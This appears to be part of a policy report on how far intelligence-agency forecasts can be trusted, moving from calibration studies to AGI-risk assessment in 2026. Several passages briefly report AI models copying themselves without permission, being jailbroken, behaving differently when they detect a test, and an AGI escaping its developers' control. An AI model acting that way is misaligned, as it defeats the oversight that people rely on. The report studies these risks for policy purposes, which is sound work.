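| Probability given | Reports: number of forecasts | Reports: share that happened | Market: number of forecasts | Market: share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 19 | 21% | 33 | 3% |
| 20–40% | 29 | 3% | 35 | 11% |
| 40–60% | 22 | 9% | 10 | 30% |
| 60–80% | 24 | 33% | 15 | 27% |
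| 80–100% | 5 | 60% | 6 | 100% |

Only about 18 of the 99 events happened, far fewer than either set of probabilities implied. Someone who knew this in advance and forecast 18 per cent for every event would have had a Brier score of about 0.15. The market scored 0.188. The reports scored 0.252, no better than forecasting 50 per cent every time. On this evidence, American analysts expected too many of these events to happen.

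Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objected that the study had mostly measured the five readers. Each reader had given a personal forecast before opening a report, and these forecasts scored 0.194, about as well as the market. The accuracy of the readers' own forecasts correlated almost perfectly with the accuracy of the forecasts they drew from the reports. Mandel concluded that the readers' opinions had influenced how they read the reports, and that the reports might have been better than they seemed. He proposed giving the same questions to the market and to analysts working in the usual way, and scoring both.

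His objection weakens the claim that the market beat the reports, but it does not fully vindicate the reports, because readers disagreed so much about what they meant. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two readers answered, their estimates differed by 50 percentage points or more. Policymakers would presumably have had the same trouble interpreting the reports, however accurate the writers' own forecasts were. The questions were probably also harder than the Canadian ones, as Stastny and Lehner suggest.

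### Whether outsiders beat analysts who had secrets

Between 2011 and 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, IARPA paid five university groups to predict hundreds of outcomes of the kind analysts worry about, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea, and judged their accuracy by Brier score. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It recruited volunteers from around the world, trained them, put some in teams and gave more weight to the forecasts of those with the best records. The project called the most accurate 2 per cent of its forecasters "superforecasters".

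In November 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30 per cent better than the average intelligence analyst who could read intercepts and other secrets. People often cite this claim as evidence that superforecasters beat the CIA.

Its main support came to be a comparison by Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, and his colleagues. They used 139 questions that ran in both the tournament and the classified prediction market from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The Good Judgment Project's best method, which pooled forecasts from ordinary volunteers and superforecasters, was 34.7 per cent more accurate than the market. Nobody compared individual superforecasters with individual analysts. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, point out that fewer than a fifth of these questions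 had closed when Ignatius wrote, so his figure may have come from somewhere else. They also concede that their company's website had described the result loosely.

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), by the research consultancy Arb and two co-authors, argues that much of the gap between the volunteers and the analysts came from how each group's forecasts were combined. The project's formula took people's latest estimates, weighted them by past accuracy and other traits, and pushed the result towards 0 or 100 per cent. The analysts had only a thinly traded market. When the project ran its own market, it did about as well as the analysts' market, and a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. Goldstein's team had also picked the winning formula after seeing the results, though they said that several others came within 2 per cent of it.

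*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, by AI Impacts, quotes a project member who described the same pattern. He said the project had beaten the analysts' market by 25 or 30 per cent, about the margin by which superforecasters were beating the project's own market.

There is good evidence that volunteers using public information can match or beat a crowd of analysts with clearances when the volunteers' forecasts are combined skilfully. The evidence does not show that an individual outsider usually forecasts better than an analyst with access to secrets. The analysts on the market also chose which questions to answer, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. Still, if secrets had been a large advantage on these questions, the analysts should have clearly beaten the project's own market, and they did not.

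### AI forecasters in 2026

AI systems are now serious competitors to human forecasters. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a test in which AI systems and people forecast future events, so the answers cannot be in the systems' training data. That year expert forecasters beat the best language model. By October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

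In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench test, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above them for the first time on questions from prediction platforms, many of which concern one-off events. However, the Institute had last polled its superforecasters in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Forecasters on the test also see a market price with the platform questions. *The Copier Line* reports that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than they would have by copying that price, and that none demonstrably beat it.

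In contests on the forecasting site Metaculus, people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, so the comparison doesn't rely on old human forecasts. In spring 2025 a team of ten professionals led the ten best AI systems by 20 points a question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the lead had fallen to 0.26 points by summer 2026, far too small to distinguish from chance, though four of the professionals still ranked above every individual AI system. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in August in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. De Neufville works with a company that makes such systems, but a year earlier he had written that they could not compete with the best people. AFP reported that AI systems finished first and second when the contest ended in September.

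So AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within months. None of these contests tested analysts or AI systems that had secret information.

### Ukraine in 2022

Some forecasts depend heavily on secrets. In the autumn of 2021 American and British agencies concluded that Russia was preparing a large-scale invasion of Ukraine. The United States sent CIA director William Burns to Moscow in November to warn Russian leaders, and Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, briefed NATO allies. In January 2022 Britain publicly named a Ukrainian politician whom it said Moscow was considering as a puppet leader. On 18 February President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to attack, and Russian troops crossed the border six days later.

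Few intelligence warnings have been as specific or as public as those before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, yet France, Germany and the Ukrainian government doubted that a full invasion was coming. Memories of the Iraq estimate were one reason. Allied agencies could also see the Russian troops, and disagreed mainly about Putin's intentions. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said afterwards that French intelligence had thought the cost of conquering Ukraine would be monstrous and that Russia had other options. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road.

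The French were right that an invasion would bring Russia heavy losses. American agencies correctly predicted the invasion but expected Ukraine's army to lose quickly, and officials told Congress that Kyiv could fall within days. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, admitted to senators in March 2022 that he had been wrong to question the Ukrainians' will to fight. Six months earlier, the agencies had overestimated the Afghan army, which collapsed much faster than they expected.

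The difference between a secret and a mystery explains much of this. Putin's plan was a secret that good sources could reveal. How hard Ukrainians would fight was a mystery, because it depended on millions of people who had not yet faced the choice, including a president whom many expected to flee. Excellent access to the Russian government could not settle that question, and may have misled analysts if Russian officials expected an easy win.

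### The pandemic warnings

American agencies had also warned of a pandemic long before Covid-19. In a 2008 report on the world up to 2025, the National Intelligence Council said a new and highly contagious respiratory illness might emerge where many people live close to animals, such as parts of China. It named coronaviruses like SARS among the possible causes. In January 2019 the agencies told Congress in their annual threat assessment that the United States and the world remained vulnerable to the next influenza pandemic or other large outbreak.

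These warnings were correct, but they were almost impossible to score because they gave no probability and, apart from the 2008 report's time horizon, no date. If an agency repeats such a warning every year, it will eventually come true. A warning that "we remain vulnerable" also does little to help a finance minister decide how many masks to buy.

The agencies could have been more precise by counting past pandemics. There were four influenza pandemics between 1918 and 2019, or about 4 per cent a year, which implies roughly a one-in-three chance of another within ten years. Only the 1918 pandemic was deadlier than Covid-19, so an analyst who counted only disasters on that scale would have estimated about 1 per cent a year, or one in ten over a decade. Either figure would have been more useful than none, and with both, leaders could have seen how much the risk depended on the severity they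 wanted to prepare for.

### Why scoring fails for novel risks

Choosing which past events to count is even harder when an event has no precedent. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note that many people doubt whether anyone can assign a probability to a unique event. Others reply that every event is unique in some way, and that its probability depends on which group of events one places it in. The tournament supports this reply for elections and border clashes, since forecasters did well even though no two questions were exactly the same. But an unfamiliar catastrophe may not fit any reasonable group, and even good forecasters can't show that their probabilities for it are right.

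Suppose one agency puts the chance of some novel catastrophe at 1 per cent a year and another puts it at 10 per cent. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 90 per cent if the lower estimate is right (0.99¹⁰) and 35 per cent if the higher one is (0.9¹⁰). Ten such years would therefore favour the lower estimate by only 2.6 to 1. A president who had thought the two equally credible should then give the lower one a 72 per cent chance of being right, which is hardly enough to dismiss the other.

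If one agency put the annual chance of a catastrophe at 1 per cent and another put it at 10 per cent, it would take about 32 years without a catastrophe for the evidence to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1. If the estimates were 0.1 per cent and 1 per cent, it would take about 330 years. Yet the difference between 1 and 10 per cent a year matters a great deal, because over 30 years they imply a 26 per cent and a 96 per cent chance of catastrophe.

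Brier scores do not help us tell which of two agencies has the better estimate of the yearly risk of a catastrophe. In each year without a catastrophe, an agency that said 1 per cent scores 0.0001 and one that said 10 per cent scores 0.01. Both scores are far better than the Canadian analysts' average, although one estimate is ten times the other. If the catastrophe happened, it would be strong evidence for the higher estimate, but too late to be useful.

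Forecasters can instead build a record on smaller questions that lead up to the large one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, recommends this for AGI, with tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. It also describes an experiment, run by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, which suggests that success at forecasting politics may not carry over to AI. Participants predicted how fast AI systems would improve on standard tests, including one of difficult mathematics problems. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were furthest off. By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters were still predicting too little progress.

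## What intelligence agencies have said about advanced AI

Tournament organisers can score forecasts about AI because forecasters commit to a number and a date. American intelligence agencies have published very few forecasts like these. Most of their public statements about AI are about what rivals are doing with it now, and far fewer are about systems that nobody has built yet.

### The threat assessment of March 2026

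The agencies' fullest public account of threats is the Annual Threat Assessment, which the National Intelligence Council prepares for Congress with the other agencies. The 2026 edition, which ODNI released on 18 March, has 34 pages, about one of which is on AI.

Two sentences on that page concern human control. In the first, the agencies write that "it is essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines" and of how AI is used. In the second, they write that military and intelligence uses of AI are risky and that engineers need to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before anyone deploys such systems widely.

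Both sentences are recommendations. In them, the agencies say that people should keep control of AI, but not how likely they think a loss of control is, how it might happen or what the early signs would be. The agencies use "probably" and "almost certainly" throughout the rest of the assessment, but they use none of their official terms for likelihood in the AI section.

They are more concrete about war. They write that armed forces have already used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions, and call this a significant shift in the nature of warfare. AI could also help design weapons, affect cyber operations and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous. They expect drones, commercial satellite images and AI to make real-time surveillance and targeting available to many armed forces.

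The agencies call China the most capable competitor in AI and write that it aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030. They credit it with a large pool of talent, extensive data, government money and a growing number of foreign partnerships. They also note that only a few regions make the advanced chips that the largest models need.

A year earlier, ODNI (2025) discussed AI mainly in its sections on individual countries, above all China. The two editions also differ in tone.

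| Subject | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the report | Mainly under individual countries | Its own heading, beside quantum computing |
| China's aim | "Almost certainly" has a national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030 | Aims to become the global leader by 2030 |
| Military use | China's army "probably" plans to use language models to deceive, to imitate people and to support attacks on networks | Armed forces have already used AI to influence targeting |
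| Propaganda | Pro-China groups used AI-generated news anchors and fake accounts to divide Americans over drugs, immigration and abortion | Not discussed in connection with AI |

The unqualified statement about China's aim is defensible because the Chinese government announced that goal in 2017. The omission of propaganda is harder to explain. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) points out that intelligence chiefs discussed it at length when they presented the 2024 assessment. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, told senators that Russia was using AI tools to influence opinion about Ukraine. The article adds that the Trump administration and its party have since dismantled much of the government's work against disinformation.

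The omission looks like politicization, because it suits a known policy preference and nothing suggests that the threat had faded. In the summer of 2026, members of the House Intelligence Committee from both parties still warned about foreign influence campaigns, and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer said that AI "super charges all of it". But the passage may have been cut when the report was reorganised, and nobody has published the drafts that could settle the question.

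### What the assessment leaves out

The agencies do not mention AGI or superintelligence in the 2026 assessment. This may be partly because it concentrates on the coming year, but they look much further ahead on other subjects. They project, for example, that the number of missiles threatening the United States will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035.

The agencies also discuss another technology that does not exist yet. Directly after the AI section, they spend less than a page on quantum computers, which could in principle break the encryption that protects banking, medical records and government secrets. They define the threshold as a computer able to break current encryption and state that no country has built one. They describe what would follow if somebody did, and list the engineering problems that make the timing unclear.

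The agencies could have written something similar about AGI. AGI is harder to define than a code-breaking computer, and experts disagree more about its consequences, but the agencies could have said so, as they did about the timing of quantum computing.

The chapters on cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction also don't mention AI, even though the agencies write in the AI section that it could affect cyber operations and help design weapons. The weapons chapter lists several advances that could lead to new biological threats, including synthetic biology and gene editing, but not AI.

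Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, filled some of these gaps when she presented the assessment to the Senate Intelligence Committee. In her prepared testimony, Gabbard (2026) said humans must remain in control of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". This is stronger than anything in the written assessment because it treats the machines themselves, and not only the people who use them, as a possible danger. She did not give an example of such a threat or say how likely it was.

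Gabbard was more specific about hacking, which she thought AI would probably accelerate. She cited an August 2025 operation in which attackers used an AI tool to steal data and extort money from governments, health services, emergency services and religious institutions. Defense One called the operation China-run, but Gabbard named no country in her prepared text. The details closely match a case that the AI company Anthropic made public that month, in which a criminal had used its model Claude against at least 17 organisations. If it is the same case, the agencies' one concrete example of harm came from what Anthropic had noticed on its own systems.

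### The cyber agencies' warning

Three months later, on 22 June 2026, the heads of six cyber security agencies gave a much more urgent warning in a joint statement, published in full as NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence closely. The agency heads wrote that frontier models, the most capable ones, would probably exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they added.

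The agency heads said that AI gives software users less time to install a fix for a newly discovered flaw before attackers exploit it, and that it lets less skilled people carry out attacks. They therefore told company boards to install fixes faster, replace software that its makers no longer support, limit who can reach important systems and rehearse their response to a break-in. They acknowledged that none of this advice was new. They also urged companies to use AI for defence, for instance to find flaws before attackers do.

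The warning has a firmer basis than most forecasts about AI. Five of the six agencies are, or belong to, organisations that intercept foreign communications, and all six help victims of attacks or defend networks, so they can watch attackers' methods change. The deadline is also only months away, so people can soon check whether the agencies were right. But the signatories did not define what would count as a transformation, so they could claim success after almost any increase in attacks. They gave no probability and described no evidence.

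The statement was also meant to persuade executives to spend money on security. Persuasion is part of the signatories' job, whereas intelligence analysts must not advocate a policy. This may explain some of the difference between the June statement and the March threat assessment, whose cyber chapter did not mention AI. But the National Security Agency contributed to both documents, and anyone who had relied on the assessment would have been poorly prepared for the statement.

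The June warning covers cyber risk only. The signatories did not discuss AGI, loss of control or a race between states.

### Long-range forecasts

Every four years from 1997 to 2021, the US National Intelligence Council published an unclassified *Global Trends* report that looked about 15 to 20 years ahead. *Global Trends 2040* (2021) listed "runaway AI" alongside engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war among the man-made risks that could damage life on a global scale. It described these as low-probability events that were hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for, but said that identifying them early could make societies more resilient. It gave no numerical probabilities.

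In August 2025 Gabbard's office announced that it would close the Strategic Futures Group, the unit that wrote these reports, as part of a plan to shrink ODNI by more than 40 per cent. It accused the group of pursuing a partisan agenda and said that a draft of the next edition had violated professional standards for analysis. Outsiders cannot judge the accusation because the office did not release the draft. Other analysts may still study long-term threats, but the agencies lost the regular publication they had used to inform the public about them.

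The agencies may also have assessed AGI in secret. A National Intelligence Estimate on the subject would probably be classified, as most recent estimates are. In the foreword to the 2026 threat assessment, the National Intelligence Council offers policymakers more information in a classified setting. The agencies may therefore know much more than they have published.

### The comparison with September 11

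Congress has pressed the subject harder than the agencies have. In July 2026 Ben Buchanan, a Johns Hopkins University professor who had been President Biden's special adviser on AI, spoke to the House Intelligence Committee. He said AI presented a challenge similar to what the 9/11 Commission had called a failure of imagination, when the government could not take seriously a threat that fitted none of its categories. "The technology is advancing faster than our institutions are adapting," he said, and private companies held the most important information.

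The point about companies is the strongest part of his comparison. Before September 11, the scattered clues were mostly in CIA and FBI files, so the government alone could have put them together. It cannot do that with AI, because only the company may know how capable its unreleased model is or how often the model has misbehaved. According to Defense One (2026), Buchanan said that companies had become an important target for foreign intelligence services, and the former national security adviser H. R. McMaster said that American efforts to catch spies had lagged well behind the threat.

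The comparison with the September 11 attacks fits less well if it means nobody had thought of the danger. Before 2001, officials had imagined hijackers crashing planes, and twenty years later the agencies publicly named runaway AI as a danger. In both cases it was harder to decide what would follow from the idea and what to watch for.

Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, used the same language as Buchanan. In remarks published by the committee, he listed rapidly advancing AI among the threats that do not fit "neatly into the bureaucratic boxes our government created decades ago", and said the country must avoid a second failure of imagination.

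The House Intelligence Committee quoted Buchanan in its 31 August 2026 review of the 9/11 Commission's report. In its own passages, the committee calls AI one of the most significant emerging challenges and worries mainly about people who use it as a tool. It says that adversaries can now mount sophisticated cyber operations, produce propaganda quickly and gather information in minutes, with little money or training, and that AI combined with biotechnology could help hostile states or terrorists as well as vaccine researchers. The committee wants the agencies to adopt advanced AI themselves so that the United States keeps its lead. Its section on new technologies does not discuss the possibility of people losing control of AI systems, which even the March threat assessment had briefly acknowledged.

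Gizmodo's *The House Intelligence Committee’s Latest 9/11 Report Has a Lot (and Nothing)* (2026) criticized the committee's review for raising alarm about AI while proposing little. It estimated that about a tenth of the review's roughly 56 pages concerned AI, including warnings about terrorists using it and about "Black Swan" risks, which are rare, extreme events that few people expect. The article found no specific measure in the review that would prevent an AI disaster. It quoted a passage in which the committee says that agencies and policymakers "must carefully consider" how to keep AI tools from terrorists, then urges the agencies to speed up their own use of AI.

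The article is short and mocking, but it is right about that passage, since a promise to consider something is not a commitment to act. In its section on new technologies, the committee does call for modernised legal powers, more technical expertise and better coordination between agencies, but it would presumably recommend the same for other technologies, such as drones. Its main subject was the reforms that followed September 11. Still, it repeated the 9/11 Commission's advice to draw up indicators of possible attacks, and it could have applied this method to AI by naming a few developments that should alarm the government.

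### Testing models instead of estimating

Some government bodies outside the intelligence agencies can test AI systems themselves instead of relying on reports about them. Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, opened in 2023. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the Commerce Department. Both had "Safety" in their names until 2025.

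The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers without permission, such as obtaining money and computing power. The models tested in 2023 succeeded about 5 per cent of the time, but by 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The institute thought a real attempt would be unlikely to work, and it had not seen any model try to copy itself unprompted. Models could also complete apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from roughly one in ten in early 2024. Models have improved a great deal since the report was published.

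In September 2025 CAISI published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common technique for getting round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models CAISI had chosen as a reference. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as evidence of American dominance and said relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

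A minister's enthusiasm is a reason to look closely at which models and tests the government chose. But DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so other researchers with enough computing power can repeat the tests. Before the Iraq war, by contrast, almost nobody outside a foreign intelligence service could question Curveball.

Testers can also collect more evidence whenever they need it. If a model's true success rate on a dangerous task were one in ten, the chance of it failing 20 times in a row would still be about 12 per cent (0.9²⁰), so testers who saw 20 failures could not be confident that it was harmless. After 100 failures in a row they could rule out a success rate that high, because the chance would be about 3 in 100,000. An analyst writing about Iraq in 2002 could not rerun events to see how often a government that behaved like Saddam Hussein's turned out to have weapons.

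Testing has limits that repeating the tests cannot remove. The results describe one model under particular conditions, and someone may later find better prompts or give the model better tools. Some models can tell when they are being tested and may then behave differently. Testers cannot examine models that a rival government keeps secret or that nobody has built yet. They also cannot tell from a high score whether anyone will use the tested ability to cause harm, or how well the victims will defend themselves.

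Uncovering hidden AI models and a rival's plans for them is normal work for intelligence agencies. Tests on today's models offer partial evidence about whether people will keep control of much more capable systems, but neither testing nor spying can settle that question. An official judging AGI risk would therefore need both intelligence and test results.

### The Director's second role

In October 2026 the White House named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead its Super Intelligence Force. The name is a little misleading, because American officials have used "Super Intelligence" since September 2026 to mean AI in general, not just systems that surpass people.

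Clayton kept his post as director, so the official who gives the president the agencies' judgements about AI now also leads a White House body on the same subject. The arrangement is practical in some ways, because the director can draw on information from all eighteen agencies, and a body that deals with AI will need to know what China and other rivals are doing. But he may have to pass on intelligence that reflects badly on his own work at the White House, which could make the agencies' estimates harder to trust.

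### Two readings of the silence

People have drawn opposite conclusions from how little the agencies have published about AGI. The journalist Ken Klippenstein, writing in September 2026, took it as a sign of sober judgement. His reading has some merit. Analysts work from evidence, and in 2002 they did great damage by claiming more than their evidence could support. The agencies also caution, in the foreword to the 2026 assessment, against thinking that every problem in the world threatens the United States or matters equally. If they have looked for signs that AGI is an imminent danger and found none, it would be reasonable for them to say little about it.

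The OODA Loop opinion article *Why Restraint Defines the 2026 Threat Assessment* offers a related defence based on secrecy. It argues that an unclassified report is meant to raise awareness, not to persuade, and that this one can't go into detail because it draws on large amounts of classified material. The argument concerns the whole assessment, not AI specifically. It is also hard to reconcile with Klippenstein's reading, because if the agencies are keeping their real views secret, the public can't know whether those views are calm or alarmed.

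A less flattering explanation is that the agencies now say almost nothing about AGI because nobody has the job of judging it. They watch foreign governments and groups, while many of the most advanced AI systems come from American companies. They have also closed the unit that had named runaway AI as a global risk.

The agencies' treatment of Taiwan is some evidence against the idea that they privately consider the risk from AGI low. In their 2026 assessment, they state that China's leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have no fixed timetable for unification, so they are willing to publish reassuring judgements on alarming subjects. They included no similar judgement about AGI, not even a repeat of the 2021 view that runaway AI was improbable.

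That is only modest evidence, because judging China's plans is much more familiar work and the agencies may have had other reasons to leave AGI out. But the absence of a warning is not a finding that there is little to fear. Before September 11, the Federal Aviation Administration had no "indication" of suicide hijackings, which meant little because nobody was looking for one. Members of Congress can find out more easily than the public whether something similar is true of AGI, since they can ask the agencies what they have written about it and who is responsible for the subject.

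## Whether these failures would recur in estimates of AGI risk

Someone who distrusts the agencies on AGI could argue from their record in four steps:

1. Intelligence agencies have misjudged threats that had no precedent.
2. They did so because of the way they work.
3. They would work in the same way on AGI.
4. Their estimates of AGI risk therefore deserve only limited trust.

The record supports the claim that agencies have misjudged unprecedented threats, sometimes by a wide margin, but famous failures are a poor guide to how often this happens. Few outsiders did better on the Soviet collapse or Iraq's weapons, so these cases give little reason to assume that someone else would have been right.

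Faulty methods explain only some of the errors. Analysts could have thought through a suicide hijacking before September 11, and the DIA could have checked whether Curveball was honest. But better methods would not have told the CIA in 1985 which year the Soviet Union would end. Although faulty methods are a reason to trust an agency less than other judges, whether people can keep control of AGI is a mystery, like the date of the Soviet collapse, and that is a reason to doubt anyone who is confident about it.

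The agencies would probably work on AGI much as they have worked on other novel threats. AGI has no base rate and no agreed warning signs, no agency is clearly responsible for judging it, and the president has an AI policy that an estimate could support or undermine. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises a September 2025 meeting at the US Capitol of about 80 people from government, industry and research. Several speakers thought the government's work on AI was fragmented and dealt mostly with current uses of the technology.

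The argument therefore holds in a modest form, but we cannot use it to predict whether the agencies would understate AGI risk, as September 11 might suggest, or exaggerate it, as Iraq might. It is more useful to ask which errors the present arrangements make likely and how an outsider could recognise them.

### Loss of control filed under familiar threats

Jim Mitre, a vice president of the research institute RAND, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that AGI poses five problems for national security. Four of those listed in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) are a decisive new weapon, a shift in the balance of power, expert help for amateurs who want to build dangerous weapons, and an unstable race between states. Government offices already follow weapons, foreign armies, proliferation and arms races. The remaining problem is that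 an AGI might become an independent actor, for instance by breaking out of its developers' computers and operating across the internet. It is hard to see which office would follow an adversary with no government, members or territory.

An official who receives a report about an AI system still has to decide who should handle it. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has investigated how AI agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in a "hacking incident" involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A cyber security analyst would normally ask who carried out a break-in and which government or gang they worked for. If nobody ordered it, the analyst may keep looking for a human culprit or close the case as a company's technical fault. FAA officials made a similar mistake when they interpreted reports about al Qaeda as fitting the pattern of hostage-taking.

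Sorting reports by incident would also split up evidence of loss of control. Participants at the Capitol meeting expected loss of control to appear as a sustained pattern of behaviour that is hard to detect or interrupt, rather than as isolated errors.

An investigator could look for this mistake in the agencies' files. If agencies have filed every case of unintended harm by an AI system under cybercrime, foreign action or software faults, they have no category for loss of control. Another sign would be an estimate that gives likelihoods for the misuse of AI by states and terrorists but none for loss of control. The new White House task force on AI is to review how organisations report data leaks, hacking and other security incidents, according to Xinhua's *美国国家情报总监出任白宫AI事务主管* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. A system that escaped its developers' control without hacking anyone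 would fall under "other security incidents". The task force will also review AI risks more widely, so it could still add a category for loss of control.

Creating a special office also has a drawback, because people whose job is to find runaway AI would have a reason to see it in ordinary software faults.

### A rival's programme overrated on thin evidence

Inspectors can count missiles but can't easily measure progress in AI, as the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in a collection of papers, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Advances lie in datasets, private code and computing clusters, which outsiders find difficult to assess. During the missile gap, analysts could not see how many missiles the Soviets had deployed, so they estimated how many a Soviet planner would want.

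An analyst today might assume that China wants what American AI companies want. Speakers at the Capitol meeting warned against this. They thought China's "AI Plus" policy put more weight on spreading AI through existing industries than on reaching AGI first. A very large Chinese data centre could serve either purpose, but an analyst who already believed in a crash programme to build AGI would probably count it as evidence of one. If nobody then found a secret training site, the analyst might conclude that China had hidden it well, as the CIA concluded that Iraq was hiding weapons production in mobile factories.

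The agencies could also underrate a rival, as they did with the Soviet bomb, but two things make overrating one more likely now. DeepSeek surprised officials in 2025, and analysts may be anxious not to miss the next Chinese advance, just as the surprise of 1991 made them anxious about Iraq. An alarming estimate would also support the government's stated aim of staying ahead, so few people in Washington would have a reason to question it.

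A false estimate of this kind could create a different danger. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. Companies once held back some models for many months before release, but now they often give outside testers days or weeks. He accepts that better-organised testing explains part of the change. If competition explains the rest, a government that raced against an imaginary rival would raise its own risk of losing control of AI.

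Reviewers can check whether an estimate overrates a threat by asking how many independent sources support it and whether analysts ever lower it when a search finds nothing. A change from "could have" to "has" without a new source would be a strong warning, because the agencies' wording on Iraq's biological weapons changed in that way.

### Findings softened because the estimator also makes policy

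Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, also leads a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force. President Trump told it to coordinate the government's work on keeping the United States ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force answers to the president and his chief of staff, and according to Xinhua it must deliver a report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. In November 2026 Clayton also took charge of the White House cyber office until the Senate confirms a permanent director, according to *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026).

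If analysts concluded that the government was adopting AI faster than anyone could make it safe, Clayton would have to tell the president that a policy he helps to run was making the country less secure. That conclusion could be softened without an order from him, because analysts know what their director is responsible for, and managers may send an awkward draft back for more work while approving a convenient one. The dismissals of 2025 have already given analysts a reason to be careful.

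There is no published evidence that Clayton has softened anything, and the arrangement could help. Betts thought that leaders' neglect of intelligence caused more trouble than poor analysis, and a director who runs AI policy is well placed to make leaders pay attention. But outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a reassuring estimate was based on evidence or convenience.

Members of Congress could check the drafts for places where "likely" became "possible" without new information, or where a dissent disappeared. They could also compare the task force's report with any estimates the agencies have written separately.

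### What should make AGI easier to judge

Analysts in 1949 had no Soviet bomb to examine, but analysts today can download a Chinese company's model, read the paper that describes it and test it as often as they like. Much of the other evidence is public too, including scores on standard tests, companies' revenues and the opinions of researchers. Outsiders can also check this evidence, so if an agency exaggerated what a released model could do, people who had used it would soon contradict the agency.

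The leading developers are also American companies, so officials can ask them directly for information that only a spy could get from a foreign laboratory. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much an outsider can learn this way. METR's staff examined confidential evidence at Anthropic, an AI company. Their main finding was that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

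But the company decides how much an outsider may publish. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. A government could demand more by law, but the US government currently relies on a voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026. Even full access would leave room for error, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

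These advantages help more with some of the three errors than with others. Testing and public evidence make it harder to exaggerate the abilities of systems a rival has released, but they don't show what it is keeping secret. With access to American companies, agencies would receive more reports of AI systems misbehaving, but somebody would still have to recognise what the reports had in common. An official can still soften an estimate despite public evidence, although the evidence makes it easier for others to notice.

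### What a secret state project would change

Some people want the government to build AGI itself. Speakers at the Capitol meeting were sceptical of such a "Manhattan Project for AI", but one serious argument for it is that a government may be better at guarding secrets. Brundage cites RAND experts who found that leading AI companies were years from reliably defending themselves against skilled state hackers.

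A secret project would remove most of the advantages described above. Outside researchers could not test its models, forecasters could not track its progress, and METR could not even report that its evidence had been redacted. Everybody who knew enough to criticise it would work on it or hold a clearance that the government could withdraw. The agencies' estimate of a rival's programme would also be the main argument for the project's budget, so officials would have a strong reason to keep the estimate high.

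Some criticism would continue inside the project. Before the Iraq war, the Energy Department's experts could argue in secret that the aluminium tubes were for rockets. They were right, and the estimate recorded their dissent, but scientists outside the government could not examine the full technical evidence and say which side had the better case.

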